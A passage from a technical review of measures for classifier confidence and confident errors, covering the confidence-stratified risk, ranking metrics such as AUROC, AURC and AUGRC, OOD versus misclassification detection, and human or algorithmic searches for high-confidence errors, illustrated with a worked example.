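where the sum covers all predictions, right and wrong. Martin-Maroto and colleagues then compute $z = (\mathrm{CSR}-1)/\sigma$, the number of standard deviations above 1. They convert it into a "risk probability" $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

They also prove that the ECE can be tiny while the CSR is arbitrarily large. The proof takes any test set with at least one wrong prediction, sets that prediction aside, and gives every other prediction a confidence equal to the accuracy of its bin, so that all the gaps are 0. (Where that accuracy is 1, the confidence is slightly below 1, since the CSR is undefined at 1.) When the wrong prediction is put back with confidence $1-\delta$, the ECE rises by about $(1-\delta)/n$ and can stay below $1/n$, but the CSR is at least $1/(n\delta)$, which grows without limit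 as $\delta$ shrinks. With 10,000 predictions and a $\delta$ of one in ten million, the ECE is below 0.0001 and the CSR is above 1,000.

The proof applies the dilution inequality to a single error, using a measure that dilution cannot keep small. It shows that such confidences exist, but not how often real classifiers produce them.

### Scores for the worked example

The next table gives each measure for the 9,950 ordinary inputs alone and for the full set of 10,000. The other 50 are OOD inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes, and it gets all of them wrong at confidence 0.99. The binned measures use ten equal-width bins.

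| Measure | Ordinary inputs only | With 50 OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.0039 | 0.0025 |
| Overconfidence error | 0 | 0.0019 |
| MacroCE | 0.451 | 0.455 |
| Confident error rate at 0.99 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| Brier score | 0.072 | 0.077 |
| Log score | 0.246 | 0.268 |
| ECD | −0.012 | 0.011 |
| CSR | 0.85 | 1.35 |

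The 50 errors add about 0.005 to the Brier score and 0.023 to the log score. Both increases are visible only because the table also has a column without the errors. MacroCE hardly changes because its average over wrong answers includes 880 ordinary errors as well as the 50 new ones. The confident error rate is small but easy to interpret, because every answer at 0.99 confidence or above is wrong.

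The CSR is most sensitive to the errors. They add 0.5 to it, and its final value is about six standard deviations above 1 (the standard deviation is 0.056), which a calibrated classifier could not plausibly reach by chance.

Even with heavier weights, though, confident errors can cancel out underconfidence in other predictions. The CSR starts at 0.85 because the ordinary predictions at 0.98 are slightly underconfident, and 15 OOD errors bring it almost exactly to 1. It takes about 26 errors to cancel the underconfidence in the ECD and 30 in the ECE. The CSR needs 33 errors to reach three standard deviations above 1, but would have needed only 17 if the ordinary predictions had been exactly calibrated.

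The CSR also dilutes rare errors at any fixed confidence. A group that makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test set, and that the classifier always gets wrong at confidence $p$, adds $\varepsilon/(1-p)$ to the CSR. One error at 0.99 among 10,000 predictions therefore adds 0.01, far less than the standard deviation. The CSR is also very sensitive to small changes in confidence. If the 50 OOD inputs had received 0.98, it would be 1.10, or 1.7 standard deviations above 1, and at 0.999 it would be 5.8. The confident error rate is more useful for a user who acts on any answer above 0.95, because the errors would harm that user equally at any of these confidences.

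### Synthetic tests

Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested the CSR on simulated predictions. They paired each of ten confidence distributions, such as uniform, bell-shaped or crowded near 1, with each of eight rules for the true chance of being right, and simulated 1,000 predictions 100 times for each pair.

The CSR detected gross overconfidence. When the true chance of being right was only half the stated confidence, at least 99% of runs exceeded three standard deviations for every distribution. Runs with underconfident classifiers almost never did.

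A milder rule set the true chance of a correct prediction to $1-\sqrt{1-p}$, which is 0.90 at a confidence of 0.99. That is ten times as many errors as the confidence implies, but only 26% of runs exceeded three standard deviations for a distribution crowded near 1, and only 30% for one crowded at both ends. For the other eight distributions, between 79% and 100% of runs did. The claim of near-perfect sensitivity in *Beyond ECE* is therefore too strong for classifiers that are often nearly certain, as many neural networks are.

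The standard deviation depends on $p/(1-p)$, which is 99 at confidence 0.99 and about a million at 0.999999. A few predictions near certainty can therefore make it so large that a big excess of errors looks unremarkable. For the distribution crowded near 1, the theoretical variance is infinite. The estimated standard deviation averaged 12 with 100 predictions and 10 with 100,000, when it should normally have shrunk by a factor of about 30. More test data would not reliably fix the problem for such a classifier.

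False alarms were rare but more common than the roughly 1.3 per 1,000 runs that the normal distribution predicts. Among calibrated classifiers, 7 of 1,000 runs exceeded three standard deviations with 100 predictions, 7 with 10,000 and 3 with 100,000.

### Fifteen real datasets

Martin-Maroto and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on 15 datasets, ten with two classes and five with more. The datasets included income records, medical data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The test data came from the same sources as the training data, so the experiments included no OOD inputs. The researchers fitted the recalibration methods on separate held-out data.

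| Recalibration | CSR above 1 by more than 1 σ | By more than 3 σ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Isotonic regression | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Platt scaling | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Isotonic regression does badly because it assigns a confidence of exactly 1 to its highest group if all the held-out predictions in that group are right. The CSR is then undefined, so the researchers capped confidences at 0.99999999. Each error at the cap adds 100 million to the sum that is divided by $n$. On a breast cancer dataset, the CSR after isotonic regression was 2.6 million, which is what three errors at the cap would give among 114 test cases. The accuracy of 97.4% also corresponds to three errors, so the method apparently gave every wrong answer near-certain confidence.

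The size of such a number means little, because a cap of 0.999999 would make it 100 times smaller. The warning is still sound, because a handful of held-out cases cannot justify a claim of certainty, and the log score, too, would be infinite without a cap. A significance test based on the ECD also indicated overconfidence on nine of the ten datasets flagged after isotonic regression, but it indicated underconfidence on the tenth, which covers forest cover types.

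Other measures can improve while the CSR gets worse. On motion-sensor recordings, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.0089 to 0.0041 and improved the Brier score, the ECD and the main CWSA score, but the CSR rose from 3.4 to 31,256. The recalibrated confidences were better on average but much worse in a few cases. A developer who only wants good average probabilities could reasonably accept this, but it would be unacceptable to one who intends to skip human review at confidence 1.

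When a single case has so much weight, one label can also change the result. After isotonic regression, the handwritten digits had a CSR of 1.02 with a standard deviation of 71. One error at the cap would have raised it by 10,000, and so would a wrong label in the test set.

The clean result for Platt scaling partly reflects underconfidence. After Platt scaling, the CSR was below 1 on 11 of the 15 datasets. On the handwritten digits, Platt scaling raised the CSR from 0.35 to 0.57 and the ECE from 0.0025 to 0.0095. With 10,000 test images, another 43 errors at confidence 0.99 would only have raised the CSR to 1. A CSR below 1 therefore does not rule out a group of confident errors like the one in the worked example.

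### What the risk probability means

$\Phi(z)$ is one minus a p-value, where the p-value is the chance that a calibrated classifier would get a CSR at least as high as the one observed. Martin-Maroto and colleagues instead describe $\Phi(z)$ as the probability that a set of confidences is risky. If the normal approximation holds, a risk probability of 95% means that 5% of calibrated classifiers would score as high or higher.

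The chance that a flagged classifier is overconfident also depends on how common overconfidence is. Suppose 10 of 100 classifiers are overconfident and all 10 get a risk probability above 95%. About 4.5 of the 90 calibrated classifiers will also score above 95%, so only about 69% of the classifiers above that threshold are overconfident.

The risk probability also doesn't measure how severe the overconfidence is. On simulated particle-physics data, the raw XGBoost model had a CSR of only 1.07 but a risk probability of 99.7%, because the standard deviation was small. On a dataset of phishing websites, the CSR was 1.52 and the risk probability 52%. To tell these cases apart, a safety reviewer would need the CSR, its standard deviation and the number of confident errors, none of which measures the harm an error would do.

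The calculation assumes that the test set is a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive. Martin-Maroto and colleagues warn that the risk probability can mislead if those inputs change after deployment. In the worked example, a test set without OOD inputs gives a CSR of 0.85 and no sign that the classifier gets every OOD input wrong with near-certain confidence.

Even if the test set includes them, the CSR doesn't show where the errors lie, because, like the ECE, it depends only on confidence and correctness.

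## The view that confidence should be judged by how well it separates errors

Many users compare a model's confidence with a threshold instead of reading it as a probability. They accept the answers above the threshold and send the rest to a doctor, a slower model or some other fallback. These users need errors to have lower confidence than correct answers, so that raising the threshold rejects the errors first. A classifier used this way is called a selective classifier.

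A calibrated classifier does not necessarily give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. If it gives every input a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, its ECE is 0, but its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that is right on 90% of inputs and gives 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one separates them perfectly, with an ECE of 0.38. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) conclude that calibration and ranking are independent requirements. Someone who wants to reject the least confident 20% of cases can find the cut-off on held-out data, whether or not the confidences are calibrated.

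### From one threshold to all of them

The most common ranking measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In failure detection, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random confidence scores give about 0.5.

The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate is the share of errors that pass a single confidence threshold, the one that keeps 95% of the correct answers. Correct answers are the positives here. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that papers on OOD detection differ in which group they call positive, so two papers can report different quantities under this name.

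Neither measure depends on how many errors there are. Selective risk does, because it is the error rate among accepted answers. Plotting it against coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers, gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under that curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages. With predictions sorted from most to least confident and $E_k$ for the number of errors among the first $k$,

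$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_k}{k}.$$

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) uses $E_k/n$ instead of $E_k/k$. This generalized risk is the number of inputs the classifier accepts and gets wrong, divided by the total number of inputs, including those it rejects.

Suppose classifiers A and B each make ten predictions and two errors. A is wrong on its most and least confident predictions, and B is wrong on its fifth and sixth most confident.

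| Coverage | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B | Generalized risk, A | Generalized risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both classifiers have an AUROC of 0.5. Both also have an AUGRC of 0.10 if we join the points of the curve with straight lines, as *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) does. But A's AURC is 0.30 and B's is 0.15.

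### How much a confident error should count

The AURC and the AUGRC weight errors differently. An error at rank $t$ adds $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$ to the AURC and about $\frac{n-t}{n^2}$ to the AUGRC. With 10,000 predictions, an error on the most confident prediction counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking in the AURC, but only twice as much in the AUGRC.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider the AURC's weighting excessive and propose replacing the AURC with the AUGRC. They accept selective risk as the right measure of how far to trust an accepted answer once a user has chosen a threshold, but they object to averaging it over all thresholds because each value ignores the rejected inputs. In a toy example with 20 predictions, the AURC improves even though accuracy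 and AUROC both fall.

The AUGRC cannot do this. With $a$ for accuracy, Traub and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

which improves whenever accuracy or AUROC does. It is half the chance that, of two random predictions, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and that one has the higher confidence. The choice matters in practice. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, the AURC had favoured the less accurate and worse-ranked of two methods because of a few very confident errors by the other, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

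The AURC's heavier weighting may be an advantage, however, for someone worried about confident errors. A user who accepts only the most confident tenth of answers would be right to prefer B to A, even though the two have the same AUGRC.

### Scores for the worked example

The next table uses the same 9,950 ordinary inputs and 50 OOD inputs, which belong to none of the classifier's classes. The last column shows the results if the classifier gives the OOD inputs a confidence of 0.60 instead of 0.99. When predictions have equal confidence, the AURC uses their expected risk, averaged over random orderings, as *ShiftGuard* (2026) recommends.

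| Measure | Ordinary inputs only | With 50 OOD inputs at 0.99 | With 50 OOD inputs at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 0.0060 |
| AUROC | 0.775 | 0.733 | 0.787 |
| Errors that pass if at least 95% of right answers do | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Selective risk at threshold 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| AURC | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| AUGRC | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.022 |

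The AUROC, AURC, AUGRC and selective risk, unlike the ECE, are all better when the OOD errors have a confidence of 0.60 than when they have 0.99. At 0.99, the AUROC falls to 0.733 because the 50 OOD errors have higher confidence than every correct answer. They therefore add nothing to the AUROC, and its old value is multiplied by 880/930. The OOD errors are diluted less in the AUROC than in the ECE because they make up 5.4% of the errors but only 0.5% of all inputs.

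The AURC nearly doubles. If errors make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs and receive higher confidence than all other inputs, they contribute about $\varepsilon(1+\ln(1/\varepsilon))$ to the AURC and at most $\varepsilon$ to the AUGRC. For 50 such errors in 10,000 inputs, these contributions are about 0.031 to the AURC and at most 0.005 to the AUGRC. For a single error, they fall to about 0.001 and at most 0.0001, so a sufficiently rare failure has little effect on the AURC either.

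### Calibration methods that do not improve the ranking

The distinction between calibration and ranking matters because improving the first often does not improve the second, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They trained networks with several methods known to improve calibration or OOD detection, then measured how well confidence separated right answers from errors on ordinary test images. The table gives the AUROC for a 110-layer network.

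| Method | Designed for | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, softmax confidence | – | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Mixup | Calibration | 0.862 | 0.846 |
| Label smoothing | Calibration | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| Focal loss | Calibration | 0.907 | 0.846 |
| Outlier exposure | OOD detection | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| Energy score | OOD detection | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| ODIN | OOD detection | 0.795 | 0.690 |

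Label smoothing trains the network towards probabilities slightly below 1, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. Outlier exposure trains on extra images that belong to none of the classes. ODIN combines temperature scaling with small changes to the input.

Focal loss cut the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7%, but the AUROC fell slightly. Focal loss did help a little on CIFAR-10, and mixup lowered the AURC on CIFAR-100 because it raised accuracy from 73.3% to 75.4%. But Zhu and colleagues also saw mostly worse results with two other network designs, and a similar pattern on ImageNet.

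Zhu and colleagues argue that these training methods reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence on all predictions, including correct ones. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy but makes easy and hard inputs harder to distinguish. They propose a training method that searches for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss, and report that it improves both calibration and failure detection.

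Temperature scaling barely changed the AUROC. Scaling keeps the order of the classes for each input, but it can change the order of confidences between inputs. Suppose one input's top class leads one rival by 2 points, another input's top class leads two rivals by 3 points each, and all other classes are far behind. Their confidences are 0.88 and 0.91. With a temperature of 2, they become 0.73 and 0.69, so the first input now ranks higher.

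### One evaluation for every cause of failure

Misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation developed as separate fields with their own tests. Jaeger and colleagues argue that all four aim to stop a classifier from failing silently, so researchers should evaluate their methods with the same test. They say this test should include ordinary errors, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes.

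In one such comparison on six datasets, no published method beat plain softmax confidence, or its average over several runs with randomly disabled units, across the whole range. OOD detection methods did best only on images from a very different setting, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier.

Jaeger and colleagues chose the AURC because a confidence method can also change the classifier's accuracy. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict errors, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-100 than confidence averaged over random runs. But averaging raised accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5% and gave a better AURC (0.067 against 0.073, where lower is better). The AUGRC also takes accuracy into account.

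They also found a numerical fault that matters for confident errors. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds confidences very close to 1 to exactly 1, so errors and correct answers become tied at the top of the range, where a cautious user would set the threshold. This rounding affected 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10 and lowered its AUROC from 0.949 in 64-bit arithmetic to 0.859.

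Combined scores are hard to compare between test sets. On CIFAR-10 images mixed with images of house numbers, Traub and colleagues report an AUGRC of 0.291 for softmax confidence, against 0.005 on CIFAR-10 alone. Right answers make up about a quarter of that mixture, so even a perfect ranking would score about 0.284. Most of the increase therefore comes from how many house-number images the mixture contains.

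### Why OOD inputs and errors need different detectors

An input can be OOD without causing an error. If a classifier of apes and bears correctly labels an ape of an unfamiliar breed, an OOD detector should flag the image, but rejecting the label would be a mistake. Jaeger and colleagues object that standard OOD tests reward a detector for flagging such images, and for keeping ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong.

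The two tasks also have different ideal rules, which Zhu and colleagues set out. To catch errors, reject an input $x$ if the true probability of its most likely class is below $1-c$, where $c$ is the cost of rejecting an answer relative to the cost of an error. To catch OOD inputs, reject $x$ if

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{ordinary})}{p(x \mid \text{OOD})} \le \frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of ordinary inputs. The first rule depends on how hard it is to choose between the known classes, and the second on how common such inputs are in each population.

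For example, two equally common classes might have normal distributions on a number line, with standard deviation 1 and means of −2 and 2. Inputs near 0 are fairly common, but the classes are equally likely there, so even the best classifier is wrong half the time. Inputs from either class almost never fall near 10, but an input at 10 is $e^{40}$ times as likely to come from the second class as from the first. The first rule rejects 0 and accepts 10, while the second does the reverse if OOD inputs are spread widely enough. A confident error on an OOD input is like the case at 10, where even perfect knowledge of the known classes would not lower the confidence.

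*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared many scores by AURC and AUGRC on two kinds of network and four image sets. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at finding ordinary errors. For strongly shifted inputs from unknown classes, scores based on distances between features were better on a convolutional network, while the best scores on a vision transformer used gradients or how well a simpler representation could reproduce the features. A developer therefore cannot assume that an OOD detector that works on one network will work on another.

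One solution is to use two scores, one for OOD detection and one for error detection. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. They extend the AURC to this setting and also report the best F1 score, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of ordinary inputs accepted and answered correctly. Using two scores instead of one helped considerably with OOD inputs very unlike the training data but added little with similar ones. The best F1 score is optimistic because it uses the thresholds that work best on the test data.

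Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, suggest that many OOD scores add little to confidence because they mostly measure how clearly the features point to one class, which confidence already reflects. Shin and Kim instead remove the main directions of variation in the features and measure how far the remainder lies from training examples of the predicted class. Combined with confidence, this score matched or improved the AUROC in 379 of 385 tests on shifted images with known classes. The gains were largest on natural shifts, but they can be small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of one network.

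### Thresholds at a new hospital

A good ranking is useful only with a suitable threshold. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks had been trained to detect the findings in the test, such as an enlarged heart, so each image had a correct answer.

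Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false. The best single error signal was usually confidence, measured as the distance from the decision threshold, but its AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.69. Keeping only the more confident half of the reported findings still helped; for one network in Hanoi, it cut the share of false findings from 57% to 42%. Heat maps showing where the network's evidence came from added almost nothing.

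The original hospital's thresholds often failed elsewhere. At Stanford, one network's detection rate for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to below 1%, although it still ranked patients with and without the condition well, with an AUROC of 0.83. This AUROC measures how well the network separates patients by disease rather than how well its confidence separates errors, but the same problem affects both. Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can push every score below a fixed threshold.

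Jaeger and colleagues found something similar when they set a threshold to limit the error rate among accepted answers to 15%. The error rate stayed within the limit on ordinary test images but exceeded it on corrupted ones. This weakens their argument that users who only need a threshold can do without calibration. Calibrated confidences would help users set a threshold in a new setting, but only if they stayed calibrated there, and they often don't.

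### What an average ranking can hide

The AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no one would use. Suppose one classifier gives half of its right answers higher confidence than any of its errors, and the other half are mixed with the errors at random. A second classifier's right and wrong answers have overlapping bell-shaped score distributions of equal width. Both can have an AUROC of 0.75. But if a user can let through only one in every 1,000 errors, the first classifier keeps half of its right answers and the second keeps less than 2%. The AUROC barely reflects this difference because false-positive rates from 0 to 0.001 contribute at most 0.001 to it.

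In the worked example, the 50 OOD errors have a confidence of 0.99, higher than that of any correct answer. A user with the same limit could not accept any correct answers, yet the AUROC fell by only 0.042.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead criticise the AUROC for ignoring the distance between the scores of ordinary and OOD inputs. They imagine two OOD detectors with a perfect AUROC, one with a wide gap between the two groups and the other with almost none. The second would fail if the threshold were slightly off. Their alternative, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), requires scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs. It plots the share of ordinary inputs flagged and the share of OOD inputs missed against the threshold, then averages the areas under the two curves. Lower is better, and the detector with the wide gap scores 0.05 while the other scores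 0.43.

The first area is simply the ordinary inputs' mean score $\bar{s}_{\text{ordinary}}$, and the second is 1 minus the OOD inputs' mean score $\bar{s}_{\text{OOD}}$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \bar{s}_{\text{ordinary}} - \bar{s}_{\text{OOD}}\bigr).$$

When the AUTC is applied to right and wrong answers instead, with 1 minus the confidence as the score, it is identical to the MacroCE of Si and colleagues. It therefore hardly changes in the worked example, and is no better than the AUROC at exposing a few extreme errors. Like MacroCE, it also gives better scores to confidences of 0 and 1 than to calibrated ones, a drawback that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge.

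Their advice on thresholds is more useful here. They recommend choosing one threshold without using the final OOD data, keeping it for all the datasets, and reporting both error rates at that threshold. Benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each OOD dataset, which a deployed system cannot do. A user who accepts answers with confidence above 0.98 needs to know how often those answers are wrong, and the selective risk at that threshold measures this more directly than any area under a curve.

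Ranking measures also do not account for the harm an error does, so a misread road sign and a mislabelled holiday photograph count equally if they have the same rank. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even if one makes its harmful errors at high confidence and the other at low confidence. The same is true of any measure computed only from the order of right and wrong answers.

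## The view that confident errors must be searched for

A measure can register a confident error only if the labelled test set contains one, and random test sets often contain none. If someone labels 100 inputs drawn at random from the 10,000 in the worked example, the chance of including at least one of the 50 OOD inputs is about 40%. The researchers in this section therefore search for confident errors deliberately. They call these errors unknown unknowns, to distinguish them from errors at low confidence, which they call known unknowns.

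Routine checks tend to miss unknown unknowns, which are errors a model makes with high confidence. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that labels photographs of cats, where a person verifies a label only if the model's confidence is low. Labelling the least confident predictions finds plenty of errors, but it makes labellers less likely to see the confident ones.

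Random sampling has no such bias, but it requires a lot of reviewing. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) calculates how much for hate speech, which appears on fewer than one web page in 1,000. If a classifier gets 5% of pages wrong, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one with hate speech that the classifier labeled harmless. Those pages also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier flagged as hate speech.

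### Paying people to beat the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit web pages that a classifier would get wrong. In the first version, workers earned 1 cent per five pages and up to 50 cents for each error. They had to wait minutes or hours for a verdict, so the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as offensive, because these were easy to find. The researchers split the task in two, so that some workers looked only for offensive pages that the classifier had passed. They also made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

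They tested the final version on one classifier for hate speech and one for adult content. For comparison, reviewers checked pages drawn in equal numbers from each confidence bin, a method that finds more errors than uniform sampling. The reviewers found errors in 9% of these pages for hate speech and 16% for adult content. Errors made up 27% of the workers' submissions for hate speech and more than 25% for adult content. A quarter of the errors the workers found had a confidence of 100%, while most of the errors the reviewers found were near the decision boundary.

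The errors the workers found also seemed to follow patterns, because a new model trained on some of them could tell missed offensive pages from wrongly flagged harmless ones among the rest. The model did poorly on the errors from the reviewers' sample, so the two procedures had found different kinds of failure.

The 27% depends on how well the workers chose their pages, so it says nothing about how often the classifier errs in use.

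### Choosing where to look

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used an algorithm to choose inputs, so that people only had to label them. In the paper's main example, a classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats learns to classify by colour, so it confidently calls a white dog a cat.

The search starts from unlabelled inputs to which the classifier gives one critical class, here "cat", with a confidence above 0.65. The first step groups inputs that have similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. The second step treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, a set-up known as a multi-armed bandit. The algorithm requests the label of one random input from each group. After that, it always draws from the group $i$ with the highest value of

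$$\bar{u}_t(i) + b_t(i),$$

where $\bar{u}_t(i)$ is the average reward from that group so far and $b_t(i)$ is a bonus that is larger for groups with few labels. An unknown unknown earns a reward of 1, and every label has a small cost. Because each draw removes an input, older results count for less as a group empties. If a group had 20 unlabelled inputs at the time of an earlier draw and has 10 now, that draw's result has half its original weight.

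Lakkaraju and colleagues used 10,000 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, 10,000 sentences labelled as subjective or objective, 50,000 Amazon reviews and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They created blind spots by removing some kinds of examples from the training data or, for the Amazon reviews, by training on electronics and testing on books. The budget was 20% of the search set. They measured success by regret, the shortfall in reward compared with always drawing from the best group, rather than by a discovery rate. Their full method had lower regret than sampling at random, labelling the inputs the classifier was least confident about, or labelling those least like the training data. On the pictures, it soon moved away from white cats, which the classifier recognised, and kept choosing white and brown dogs.

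The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features distinguish the clusters. The researchers acknowledge that if the features don't distinguish them, no algorithm will do better than a blind search. In their experiments, they removed whole groups from the training data, which made confident errors more likely to cluster.

A bandit also has little reason to leave a group that pays well. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that the best bandit policy's first discoveries among the cat and dog pictures were mostly tabby cats near a cage. They proposed rewarding a set of discoveries for how well it covers the test inputs:

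$$U = \sum_{x} p_x \cdot \max_{q \in S}\, \mathrm{sim}(x, q)$$

Here $S$ is the set of errors found, $p_x$ is the confidence on test input $x$, and the similarity falls quickly with distance. A second caged tabby adds almost nothing to the score. A greedy search, which always requests the label with the highest expected gain, scored 24 to 46% higher on this measure than a version of the bandit on the same four tasks. On average, it reached 60.9% of the score of a greedy search given the locations of all the errors.

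### Errors beyond the expected number

A threshold of 0.65 is low, because a calibrated classifier gets 35% of its answers wrong at that confidence. Even at 0.99, it should be wrong ten times in 1,000 predictions. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that earlier searches counted such errors as discoveries even though the confidences had announced them. They divide the number of errors found by the number that the confidences of the labelled inputs $Q$ imply:

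$$\mathrm{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found in } Q}{\sum_{i \in Q}(1-p_i)}$$

This standardized discovery ratio is 1 on average if the labelled inputs are a random sample and the classifier is calibrated. The next table gives the expected results of labelling 100 of the 10,000 inputs in the worked example. The OOD inputs have a confidence of 0.99 except in the last row, where they and 6,000 ordinary inputs all have a confidence of 0.98.

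| Inputs labelled | Errors found | OOD errors found | Implied errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.3 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| Least confident | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Most confident | 50.8 | 50 | 1.5 | 34 |
| Most confident, OOD inputs at 0.98 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Labelling the least confident inputs finds twice as many errors as random sampling, but their low confidence already made all of these errors expected. Confidence can sometimes guide the search for confident errors too, as in the third row, where the failures have the highest confidence in the test set. It no longer helps when thousands of correct answers have the same confidence as the failures.

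The ratio of observed to implied errors should be reported with the number of observed errors. If someone labels 50 inputs that a classifier gave a confidence of 0.99, the implied number of errors is 0.5, so a single error gives a ratio of 2. A calibrated classifier would make at least one error in 39% of such samples.

Maurer and Bennette also found a flaw in the coverage measure. It rewards errors that lie near confident predictions, whatever the confidence of the errors themselves. On all four datasets, simply labelling the least confident inputs scored higher on it than the search designed to maximise it. Their replacement borrows from the problem of where to build warehouses so that each brings in revenue and no customer is far from one:

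$$W = \sum_{q \in S} \ln\frac{1}{1-p_q} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \min_{q \in S} d(x,q)$$

The first term is the log score's penalty for a wrong answer, so an error made at 0.99 confidence counts about 4.4 times as much as one made at 0.65. The second is the average distance from a test input to the nearest discovered error. After each label, a small logistic regression re-estimates which inputs the model is likely to get wrong.

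They ran each search on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs, with 100 labels per run. On the two sets of film sentences, where overconfidence peaked just above the threshold, all the methods had similar discovery ratios. On Amazon reviews and animal pictures, where it peaked at higher confidence, the new search usually did best. Its median ratio on the pictures was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. The gain is modest, and nobody knows in advance where a classifier's overconfidence will peak.

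### Adversarial distance

In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) measured how much an image must change before the classifier changes its answer, rather than using confidence or the position of an input among its neighbours. They reasoned that a confident answer based on a superficial cue should be unusually easy to overturn.

For each image, an algorithm starts from a heavily altered version that the classifier labels differently. It then moves step by step towards the original, keeping the different label, until it can make the alteration no smaller. The researchers record the average change per pixel and fit a curve to estimate the typical change at each confidence level. The adversarial distance is the observed change minus the typical change, and people label the images with the lowest distances first. Ranking the images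 requires many queries to the classifier but no human labels.

They tested the method on three classifiers, each with a different fault. One was trained without images of black cats, one was trained to classify faces in colour photographs but tested on greyscale ones, and one was trained for too long on pictures of footwear. They calibrated all three by temperature scaling. Each of 1,000 runs used 2,000 images classified with confidence above 0.65 and allowed up to 50 labels.

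On cat and dog images, the search found errors at about four times the implied rate after 20 labels and more than twice the implied rate after 50. The bandit, the coverage search and random sampling all stayed near the implied rate. Many of the errors the search found early were images of dogs with light fur or light backgrounds, which fits the gap in the training data. Because the search's advantage shrank as it went on, the method is best for producing a short list of errors.

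Bennette and colleagues point out that a ratio above 1 from a guided search does not prove that a classifier is overconfident overall. Suppose a classifier makes 6,000 predictions at confidence 0.98 and 120 are wrong, which is the number expected at that confidence. A search that found only those 120 would have a ratio of 50, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated on average. If the search follows a rule fixed in advance, such as low adversarial distance, a high ratio is evidence of overconfidence on the inputs the rule selects.

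### Slices and their descriptions

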